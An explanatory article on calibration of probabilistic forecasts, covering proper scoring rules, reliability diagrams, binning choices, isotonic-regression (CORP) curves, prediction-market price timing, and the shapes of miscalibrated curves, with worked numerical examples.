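# Calibration curves for probabilistic predictions, and why models trained by maximum likelihood are often miscalibrated

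## What does it mean for a probability forecast to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days to which she gives 20%, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Prediction markets, medical risk scores, image classifiers and language models also produce numbers that people read as probabilities, and anyone who acts on such a number, for example by ordering a biopsy, needs it to be calibrated. Statisticians and engineers fit most predictive models by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This method favours accurate probabilities, but the resulting models are often miscalibrated.

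### The definition

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or model gives for an event before the outcome is known. The event must be defined clearly enough that people can later agree whether it happened. In US public weather forecasts, "precipitation" means at least 0.01 inch at a given point, in practice the official rain gauge (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). Murphy and Winkler's questionnaire to almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters showed that many used a different definition. In an experiment in St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave both the chance of rain at particular gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. On about 8% of occasions, they gave the whole area a lower chance than one of its gauges, which is impossible because rain at a gauge is also rain in the area. A forecaster who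 has the wrong event in mind can look miscalibrated even if she judges the weather well.

Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let $x$ stand for whatever the forecaster knows about the case, and let $f(x)$ be the forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if

$$E[\,y \mid f(x) = v\,] = v$$

for every value $v$ that she uses. The left-hand side is the average outcome over all the cases with forecast $v$. Since each outcome is 1 or 0, that average is simply the share of those cases in which the event happened.

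Calibration requires a forecast to match the observed frequency across all the cases that receive it, even if the frequency varies with the circumstances. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on two equally common types of day, when the chance is actually 10% on one type and 70% on the other. It rains on 40% of these days overall, so she is calibrated, although a forecaster who could tell the two types apart would say 10% on the first and 70% on the second.

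A single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the day should still stay dry three times in ten. Ten such days are still weak evidence, because if each independently has a 70% chance of rain, exactly seven will be wet only about 27% of the time. The statistician A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, therefore defined calibration over a long, in principle infinite, sequence of forecasts. He saw an advantage in not having to specify the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, a notion he doubted had any practical meaning. *The calibration question* (1984) uses the same point as a criticism, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event and that calibration belongs to a person's whole body of opinion.

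### Calibration without skill

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says 30% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because $v$ only ever takes the value 30% and it rains on 30% of the days. Her forecasts give the town's overall rate of rain, but they are otherwise nearly useless because they don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Dawid's paper contains a test that exposes this weakness by checking only the days that follow a wet day. If rain tends to persist, it will fall on more than 30% of those days, so she is calibrated over the whole year but not on a subset that anyone could have picked out in advance.

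*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes three forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. The first says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and the second says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. The third says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. His forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but they are miscalibrated because it rains every time he says 75% and never when he says 25%. They are underconfident, meaning they lie closer to the base rate (the overall frequency, here 50%) than the observed frequencies do. Overconfident forecasts lie further from the base rate than the observed frequencies.

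The 50% forecaster lacks refinement, which is how well forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that don't, regardless of the probabilities assigned. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labeling each bin. Refinement depends on how well the days are sorted, while calibration depends on whether each label matches how often the event happens in that bin.

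DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, defined this comparison precisely for calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as B if randomly replacing each of A's forecasts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that forecast, can produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. For example, replacing every forecast from an always-right forecaster with the base rate gives the base-rate forecaster's predictions, but the reverse is impossible. The always-right forecaster is the most refined, and the base-rate forecaster is the least. Between these extremes, there are many pairs in which neither forecaster is more refined than the other.

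DeGroot and Fienberg also point out that averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce a miscalibrated forecast. In the town with 30% wet days, averaging the always-right forecaster with the one who always says 30% gives a forecast of 65% on every wet day and 15% on every dry day. It therefore rains every time the forecast is 65%.

Good calibration should also not be mistaken for expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it without using any meteorology. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure using random choices can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use a score that also reflects refinement. Calibration is still useful, because a calibrated probability can be taken at face value.

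### The Brier score and log loss

The score they recommend is the oldest in the field. For forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the Brier score is the mean squared difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. It takes its name from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. His example was a set of ten real forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his scale. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and no other constant would have done better.

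Log loss is the mean of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Let that probability be $q$ and the stated one $p$. The expected scores for a single forecast are

$$\text{Brier:}\quad q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

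$$\text{log loss:}\quad -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \quad \text{with slope } \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first is smallest at $p=q$ because a square cannot be negative. The second falls while $p$ is below $q$ and rises when $p$ is above $q$, so its minimum is also at $p=q$.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If rain has a 30% chance, an honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected distance of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected distance of 0.30. A forecaster scored this way therefore gets the best expected score by claiming that rain is impossible.

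The same forecast is ideal under both the Brier score and log loss, but the two scores penalize bad mistakes very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. At zero, the log loss is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Because no forecaster is perfect, the choice of score always matters.

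Log loss is also the link to maximum likelihood. Suppose a model with adjustable parameters gives probability $p_i$ to the event in case $i$. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole record of outcomes. If the outcomes are independent given what the model knows about each case, it is a product:

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}.$$

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of predictions $n$. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two events that happen and 0.3 to one that does not, the likelihood is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.336$, and the log loss is $-\ln(0.336)/3$, or about 0.36. Because the logarithm increases with its argument, the parameters with the highest likelihood are those with the lowest log loss. Machine-learning engineers usually call the log loss cross-entropy.

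A model trained this way is not necessarily calibrated. It would be if training searched over all possible predictors, because the best of them outputs the true probabilities, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Real training searches a much smaller set, which may not include that predictor.

### More than two outcomes

When an event has three or more possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and "calibrated" can mean several things. The table shows forty winter days. The numbers in the first row come from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021); the weather and the other rows are made up.

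| Number of days | Forecast for rain, snow, dry | Days with rain, snow, dry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 3, 5, 2 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 4, 5 |

*Confidence calibration* concerns only the most likely outcome in each forecast. The forecaster is calibrated in this sense because that outcome occurred on four of the ten days when its probability was 0.4, five of the ten days when it was 0.5, and twelve of the twenty days when it was 0.6.

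*Class-wise calibration* requires the forecast probabilities for each outcome, considered separately, to match how often that outcome occurs. Rain fell on six of the twenty days with a forecast of 0.3 and on four of the twenty days with a forecast of 0.2. The probabilities for snow and dry weather also match their frequencies. The forecaster is class-wise calibrated only because errors cancel across rows. In the first row, rain came on 40% of days and snow on 20%, although the forecast was 30% for each.

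*Full calibration* does not allow that cancelling. It requires every outcome to occur with its stated frequency among all the days with the same complete list of probabilities, and every row of the table fails this test. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on whether the day will be wet or dry, and loses calibration only when "wet" is divided into rain and snow. DeGroot and Fienberg had already noted that this could happen. The failure is harmless for someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella, but not for the crew that has to plough the roads. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the general point that full calibration matters most where a less likely outcome could do serious harm.

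Full calibration implies the other definitions, but class-wise calibration does not imply confidence calibration. For example, an outcome with a forecast of 0.4 might occur too rarely when it is the most likely outcome and too often when another outcome is more likely. A class-wise check would combine these cases, so the errors could cancel out. Textbooks such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) nevertheless tend to rank the definitions by strength, with confidence calibration weakest and full calibration strongest.

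Confidence calibration has a similar blind spot, because it pools every top answer with the same probability. A diagnostic model could be right 80% of the time when it names one disease with confidence 0.6, and 40% of the time when it names another with the same confidence. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes holding the named answer fixed as well, on the sensible ground that the patient hears both the disease and the number. (Other writers use "top-label calibration" as a synonym for confidence calibration, which does not help.)

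Most published work still checks only confidence calibration, largely because full calibration takes far more data to check. With ten possible outcomes and probabilities rounded to tenths, the top probability can take at most ten values, but there are 92,378 possible lists of all ten probabilities, so few cases will share the same list. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to tell a fully calibrated forecaster from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

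### Where the idea comes from

Meteorologists were the first to work on this. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, cited articles from 1906 and 1920 on weighting forecasts and on stating the chance of rain as a percentage. He worried that forecasters tailor their forecasts to the scoring method, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In the same paper, he compared 85 rain forecasts with the observed frequencies and found that the two were related, but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of what makes a score proper.

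The National Weather Service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers a large record to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration.

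Five years later, Dawid proved that a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if her probabilities obey the laws of probability and she learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose that each day she names a temperature she thinks has a 50% chance of being exceeded. Even if 80% of the days so far have been hotter than the temperatures she named, she must put this down to chance. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster has, or should have, that much faith in her own forecasts.

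## How is a calibration curve built?

A calibration curve shows, for each probability a forecaster gave, how often the predicted events happened. Meteorologists call it a reliability diagram. Building one requires only a list of past forecasts and their outcomes, so the method works for a person, a betting market or a neural network.

Suppose a forecaster has made 200 forecasts and used only five probabilities:

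| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Histogram (one block = 10 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 8 | 16% | █████ |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% | ████ |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | ██ |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | ████ |
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | █████ |

The observed frequency is the number of events divided by the number of forecasts, which in the first row is 8/50, or 16%. Each row gives one point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The five points are (0.1, 0.16), (0.3, 0.35), (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.65) and (0.9, 0.84), and straight lines connect them to form the curve. The plot also includes the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the observed frequency equals the forecast. Events happened more often than forecast at points above the diagonal and less often at points below it.

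This forecaster's curve crosses the diagonal at 50% and is flatter than the diagonal, because events she considered unlikely happened more often than she forecast and those she considered likely happened less often. Of the 200 events, 100 happened, so the base rate is 50%. All her forecasts except the 50% ones are 5 or 6 points further from the base rate than the observed frequencies are, so she is overconfident in this record.

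The histogram shows how many cases lie behind each point and how much of the probability scale the forecaster uses, which the curve alone does not. Someone who said 50% all 200 times would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and only the histogram would show that it rests on 200 forecasts. The UK Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* treats the two plots as a pair. Meteorologists call forecasts "sharp" when they cluster near 0% and 100%.

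Such tables are older than the plots. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces them to a 1920 article by Hallenbeck. He grouped the days in six months of rain forecasts by their forecast chance of rain (10–20%, 20–30% and so on) and listed the share of rainy days in each group.

### Sorting forecasts into bins

Hallenbeck's grouping is unnecessary when a forecaster uses five round numbers. A statistical model, however, might give 0.683 to one case and 0.684 to the next. If no two forecasts are the same, every "observed frequency" is either 0 or 1, and the plot is just two rows of dots. Analysts therefore sort the forecasts into bins and treat each bin as one group. For a bin $k$ that contains $n_k$ forecasts, the point to plot is the pair of averages

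$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} p_i, \qquad \bar y_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} y_i ,$$

the mean forecast and the observed frequency.

Some analysts plot the midpoint of the bin instead of the mean forecast. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a web tool from the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, uses ten bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. This does little harm when the forecasts are spread evenly within each bin, but it can badly distort a record of round numbers. In the 200-forecast record, every forecast falls exactly on the border between two such bins. The analyst has to decide whether 10% belongs with 10–20% or with 0–10%, and the decision changes the curve:

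| Forecast | Observed frequency | Midpoint if the forecast joins the upper bin | Midpoint if it joins the lower bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% | 95% | 85% |

With the upper bins, the forecaster looks almost perfect at the low end and about 10 points too high at the top. The lower bins make her look about 10 points too low at the bottom and almost perfect at the top. Both results are wrong, and plotting the mean forecast avoids the problem.

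Midpoints are also misleading in the lowest and highest bins, where forecasts tend to cluster near 0% or 100%. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets on a large prediction exchange, used a lowest bin of 0–5%. If most prices in such a bin were around 1%, and 1% of those events happened, plotting the bin at its mean price would put the point on the diagonal, but plotting it at the midpoint of 2.5% would put the point below.

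The number of bins is harder to choose. Wide bins let errors cancel. If all 200 forecasts go into one bin, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the point indicates perfect calibration even though the forecaster is overconfident. Splitting the forecasts at 50% reveals the overconfidence. The 90 forecasts below 50% average 18.9% but came true 24.4% of the time, while the other 110 average 75.5% but came true 70.9% of the time. Narrow bins contain so few forecasts that chance moves the points up and down.

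Bins can have equal width, with each covering the same length of the probability scale, or equal size, with each holding the same number of forecasts (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, 2022). Equal-width bins are easy to read but can be nearly empty. Equal-size bins avoid this, but they may have to split up forecasts with the same value. For the 200-forecast record, five equal-size bins would hold 40 forecasts each, but there are 50 forecasts of 10%, so ten of them must go into the second bin. Nothing in the forecasts determines which ten, so the choice could depend on the order of the rows in a spreadsheet. If those ten included all 8 of the events among the 50 forecasts, the first bin would show a frequency of 0%, and if they included none, it would show 20%.

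### Sampling noise and consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely have all her points on the diagonal. If $n$ independent events each have probability $p$, the observed frequency typically misses $p$ by about one standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For the 50 forecasts at 90%, this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 50}$, or about 4 percentage points. The observed 84% is 6 points low, or about 1.4 standard errors. If each event really had a 90% chance, 42 or fewer of the 50 would occur about 12% of the time, so the shortfall is not surprising.

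Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed putting this information on the plot itself. Their *consistency bars* show the range in which each observed frequency would plausibly fall if the forecasts were calibrated. To compute them, one treats each forecast as the true probability, simulates outcomes, recalculates the frequencies, and repeats this many times. The method works with any choice of bins. For the 200-forecast record, the binomial distribution gives the ranges directly. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

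| Forecast | Standard error | Range if calibrated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 4% to 18% | 16% |
| 30% | 7.2 points | 17.5% to 42.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 30% to 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 7.2 points | 57.5% to 82.5% | 65% |
| 90% | 4.2 points | 82% to 96% | 84% |

All five points fall inside their bars, so no single point is good evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated. But each bar covers only one point, and here the misses form a pattern. A forecast of 10% is also a forecast of 90% that the event will *not* happen. Counting both kinds of forecast together, she was 90% sure 100 times and right 84 times. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 4% of the time, which makes overconfidence fairly likely but far from certain. More data would give a clearer answer. With 225 forecasts at 90%, the standard error would fall to 2 points, and an observed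 84% would be three standard errors below 90%.

Both the formula and the simulation assume that the outcomes are independent, which they often aren't. Rainy days come in runs, so 50 forecasts from one wet month contain less information than 50 forecasts scattered over several years. One way to allow for this is to resample blocks of consecutive days, which keeps the runs intact. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) used such a method, with 1,000 resamples, to draw 95% bands around the curves of three sets of weather forecasts.

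### Choosing the bins by isotonic regression

Bars make the noise visible, but the analyst still has to choose the bins, and the curve can depend heavily on that choice. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) used 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. They drew the curve for one forecasting method with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three curves were drastically different. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 25%, as they noted in the preprint, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020).

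With ten bins for 92 days, each bin holds about nine days on average, so a single extra wet day raises a typical point by about 11 percentage points, and moving a border slightly can easily shift a wet day from one bin to the next. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that this instability remains with equal-size bins, mostly because of repeated values at the borders, and that it can persist even in large data sets.

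Their alternative, which they call CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve that fits the outcomes as closely as possible without ever falling. The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* computes this curve exactly. It starts with each case as its own group and goes from the lowest forecast to the highest. Whenever a group's average outcome is lower than that of the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their common average. If the merged group is then lower than the group before it, the algorithm merges those too.

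Eight forecasts are enough to run it by hand:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the third | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two outcomes, 0 and 1, are in order. The third is 0, which is less than 1, so the algorithm merges the second and third cases and assigns each the value 1/2. The fourth outcome is also 0, which is less than 1/2, so it joins the group, which now has one event in three cases and an average of 1/3. The fifth outcome, 1, is in order, but the sixth is 0, so the algorithm merges those two cases and assigns each 1/2. This is above 1/3, and the last two outcomes are both 1, so no further merging is needed.

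The CORP curve plots these final values against the original forecasts. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the share of events in that bin, so the analyst gets binned frequencies without having to choose the borders. These values have the lowest Brier score on the data of any set of values that never decreases as the forecast rises. In the example, the score falls from 0.20 to about 0.15. The same values also have the lowest log loss, or equivalently the highest likelihood, and the best score under any other proper scoring rule.

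In the 200-forecast record, the observed frequencies of 16%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 84% are already in increasing order, so the algorithm leaves them unchanged and the CORP curve is the one drawn at the start. If the event had occurred in only 6 of the 20 cases forecast at 50%, the observed frequency for that group would have been 30%, below the 35% for forecasts of 30%. The algorithm would then have merged the two groups into one with 20 events in 60 cases, and the curve would have been flat at 33% between forecasts of 30% and 50%.

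In Niamey, the flat stretches were long. One method, the European weather centre's ensemble, runs 52 simulations with slightly different settings. Its forecast is the share of simulations that produce rain. Forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52, or roughly 40% to 81%, formed a single bin in which it rained 48% of the time. An observer could therefore learn little from whether the ensemble gave a 45% or an 80% chance of rain.

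Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested CORP in simulations where they knew the true curve. They compared it with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and with equal-size bins whose number grew with the data. CORP had the smallest average squared error at every sample size, and its lead was largest when the forecasts were unevenly distributed and took many different values. In further simulations where the true curve was almost flat, a very small number of bins did slightly better than CORP, but the same choice did badly almost everywhere else.

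These experiments also show why no fixed number of bins is right for every data set. With $m$ equal-size bins and $n$ forecasts, each bin holds about $n/m$ cases, so the squared error due to noise grows in proportion to $m/n$. The squared error due to grouping different forecasts together shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$. The sum of the two is smallest when $m$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$, so the best number of bins about doubles when there is eight times as much data. If forecasts can take any value, a curve built with a fixed number of bins generally won't converge on the true curve, however much data there is. CORP achieves the best rate of convergence without anyone having to choose $m$.

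CORP's main weakness is its assumption that the curve never falls, which is also what makes it stable. If a model's most extreme forecasts were less reliable than its moderate ones, the true curve would fall at that end, but CORP would draw a flat line there. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that forecasters already dismiss falling curves as artefacts. That is usually sensible with 92 days of data, but less so with a million cases, where a binned plot is a useful check. The ends of a CORP curve also need care because they can depend on very few forecasts. In the eight-case example, the curve's 0% value is based on one forecast and its 100% value on two.

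For this reason, CORP plots normally also come with bands. *Consistency bands* lie around the diagonal and, like Bröcker and Smith's bars, show where the curve could fall if the forecasts were calibrated. *Confidence bands* lie around the estimated curve and show where the true curve could plausibly be. Dimitriadis and Jordan's software, *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, can produce either, at a default level of 90%. In its resampling mode, it draws cases at random from the record, simulates new outcomes for them, reruns the algorithm and records how much the resulting curves vary. It simulates the outcomes from the original forecasts for a consistency band, and from the values the algorithm assigned to those forecasts for a confidence band.

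A consistency band suits someone who wants to know whether a forecaster is miscalibrated at all. Someone who already knows the forecaster is miscalibrated, and has to act on the forecasts, needs the curve itself and a confidence band. *A User-Focused Approach* gives the example of a user who wants to act whenever the chance of an event is at least 40%. With a forecast called AutoFcst, that user should act once the stated probability reaches about 23%, because the event happened about 40% of the time when AutoFcst gave that probability.

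*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) later applied CORP to forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. It found that two of the four forecasters it compared, the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin, had overstated the chance of a flare. Binned plots remain common, though *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that they are sensitive to the choice of bins and suggests isotonic regression as a stable alternative. Isotonic regression can also correct a model's forecasts, by replacing each one with the frequency the curve gives for it.

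### Smoothed curves

Binning and CORP are both ways of estimating the average outcome at each forecast value, a problem that statisticians know as regression. Błasiok and Nakkiran argue that machine-learning researchers would have had fewer disputes about bins if they had seen it this way, because the right method depends on what one expects the true curve to look like. CORP suits a curve that never falls. If the curve should instead be smooth, one can drop the bins and take a weighted average of all the outcomes, with the most weight on cases whose forecasts are close to the value in question:

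$$\hat\mu(v) = \frac{\sum_i K(v, p_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(v, p_i)} .$$

Here $\hat\mu(v)$ is the height of the curve at forecast $v$, and $K$ is usually a bell-shaped function that shrinks as $p_i$ moves away from $v$. Its width, called the *bandwidth*, has the same role as bin width did before. In the 200-forecast record, a bandwidth of 0.05 barely moves the five points, because the groups are 0.2 apart. At a bandwidth of 0.1, each 70% forecast gets about 14% as much weight as a 90% forecast in the calculation of the curve's height at 90%, which lowers the point there from 84% to 82%. Too much smoothing therefore makes the forecaster look more overconfident than her record does.

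A smoothed curve has no jumps at bin borders, but someone has to choose its bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran set it automatically, based on the amount of miscalibration in the data. They also reflect the bell curve at 0 and 1 so that none of its weight falls outside that range. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, used their software but fixed the bandwidth at 0.05. Its plots have a thicker line where there are more forecasts and separate histograms for right and wrong answers, which helps readers see which parts of the curve are based on few forecasts.

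### Forecasts that change over time

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays \$1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. The price may change thousands of times before the outcome is known, so anyone drawing a calibration curve must first decide which price to use.

Averaging the price over the market's life gives a misleading calibration curve. Suppose a market on whether a coin will land heads has one price before the toss and one after it. The first price is 50%, and half of these markets end in heads. The second is 100% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails, so the market is perfectly calibrated at both moments. But the average price is 75% when the coin lands heads and 25% when it lands tails. On a calibration curve, events at 75% always happen and events at 25% never do, so the market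 looks badly underconfident. This happens because the average includes prices from after the toss, when the outcome was already known, so it isn't a real forecast.

The LessWrong forum question *prediction markets are consistently underconfident* concerns an S-shaped curve on the website calibration.city, where prices seemed to stay too close to 50%. The curve used time-averaged prices. When one commenter instead used the price at each market's halfway point, the play-money site Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated and Kalshi, if anything, overconfident, although the forecasting site Metaculus still looked underconfident.

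Real markets can also be underconfident at a fixed moment, so averaging is not the whole explanation. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably calibrated shortly before a market closed, but further ahead they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. One reason commenters on LessWrong gave is the cost of tying up money. A trader who is certain of an outcome a year away, and could earn 5% interest elsewhere, has no reason to pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that will pay \$1.

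Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the effect of timing on a much larger scale, with 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He used the logit of the price, which is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and fitted the equation

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p) .$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the prices are calibrated. A slope $b$ above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before the close and 1.32 for trades more than a month before it. With $a=0$, a slope of 1.32 turns a price of 70% into a probability of about 75%, since $\text{logit}(0.7)=0.85$ and $1.32 \times 0.85 = 1.12$, which is the logit of 0.75. In weather markets, prices were too extreme in the last hour and too close to 50% more than a month ahead, so a single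 curve for all these trades would hide both errors. The slopes were 0.69 and 1.37, which turn a price of 70% into probabilities of about 64% and 76%, respectively.

Le's curves count each trade, rather than each market, as one prediction, so heavily traded contracts dominate the result. A contract with a million trades has a million prices but only one outcome, so error bars that treated every trade as an independent case would be far too narrow.

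Even a fixed moment can mislead if the analyst picks it with hindsight. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, used each market's price three days after it opened, halfway through its life and three days before it was settled. On average, these prices overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 8, 6 and 1 points respectively. But the analysis excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a reader objected that nobody could have known either fact at the time of the early forecasts.

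The objection matters because a market on whether something will happen by a deadline usually settles early only if the thing happens. Leaving out short-lived markets therefore removes mostly "yes" outcomes and makes the remaining prices look too high, which is the bias the analysis reported. The safe course is to choose both the moment and the sample using only what was known at that moment, for example by taking every market still open 30 days after it began. The author accepted the criticism and tried to redo the analysis, but when a market settles early, Manifold overwrites its planned closing date. The original dates were gone, so the author decided to take the post down.

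## What does a near-perfect or a poor curve show?

A reader can use the shape of a calibration curve to correct the forecasts. If the curve follows the diagonal, the forecasts need no correction. Most other curves are too flat, too steep, or entirely above or below the diagonal. The equation that Le fitted to market prices, $\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p)$, can produce all of these shapes. The table lists how often events happen after each forecast, calculated from this equation.

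| Forecast | Calibrated ($a=0$, $b=1$) | Overconfident ($a=0$, $b=0.5$) | Underconfident ($a=0$, $b=2$) | Forecasts too low ($a=\ln 2$, $b=1$) | Forecasts too high ($a=-\ln 2$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 1% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 16% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 84% | 82% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

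Each of these errors can come from a simple mistake in handling evidence. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so the effects add on the logit scale. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and reads two reports that she takes to be independent, although both repeat the same source. She counts the same evidence twice, so her logit is twice what it should be. When she says 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence supports only 3 to 1, or 75%. Her curve is the overconfident one in the table.

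Averaging forecasts tends to make them underconfident. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, see independent evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Each has evidence worth odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying these gives combined odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Committees are prone to this, and so are computer systems that average several forecasts of the same event.

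A curve wholly above or below the diagonal often comes from a wrong base rate. Suppose a diagnostic model is fitted at a clinic where a third of the patients have the disease (odds of 1 to 2), then used at a second clinic where half of them have it (1 to 1). If the disease looks the same in both places, the true odds for every patient at the second clinic are twice what the model gives. Of the patients with a forecast of 50%, 67% are ill, and the whole curve lies above the diagonal.

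Over the full scale, the underconfident curve is S-shaped, lying below the diagonal for predictions under 50% and above it for predictions over 50%. The overconfident curve is a reversed S, flatter than the diagonal in the middle and very steep near the ends. With $b = 0.5$, events given a 1% chance happen about 9% of the time, so an insurer that priced that risk at 1% would collect about a ninth of what it paid out.

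The 200-forecast record from the previous section fits this pattern with $a = 0$ and $b$ of about 0.75. The standard error of $b$ is about 0.11, so $b$ is a little over two standard errors below the calibrated slope of 1. This is somewhat better evidence of overconfidence than any single point on her curve, because the fit uses all 200 forecasts.

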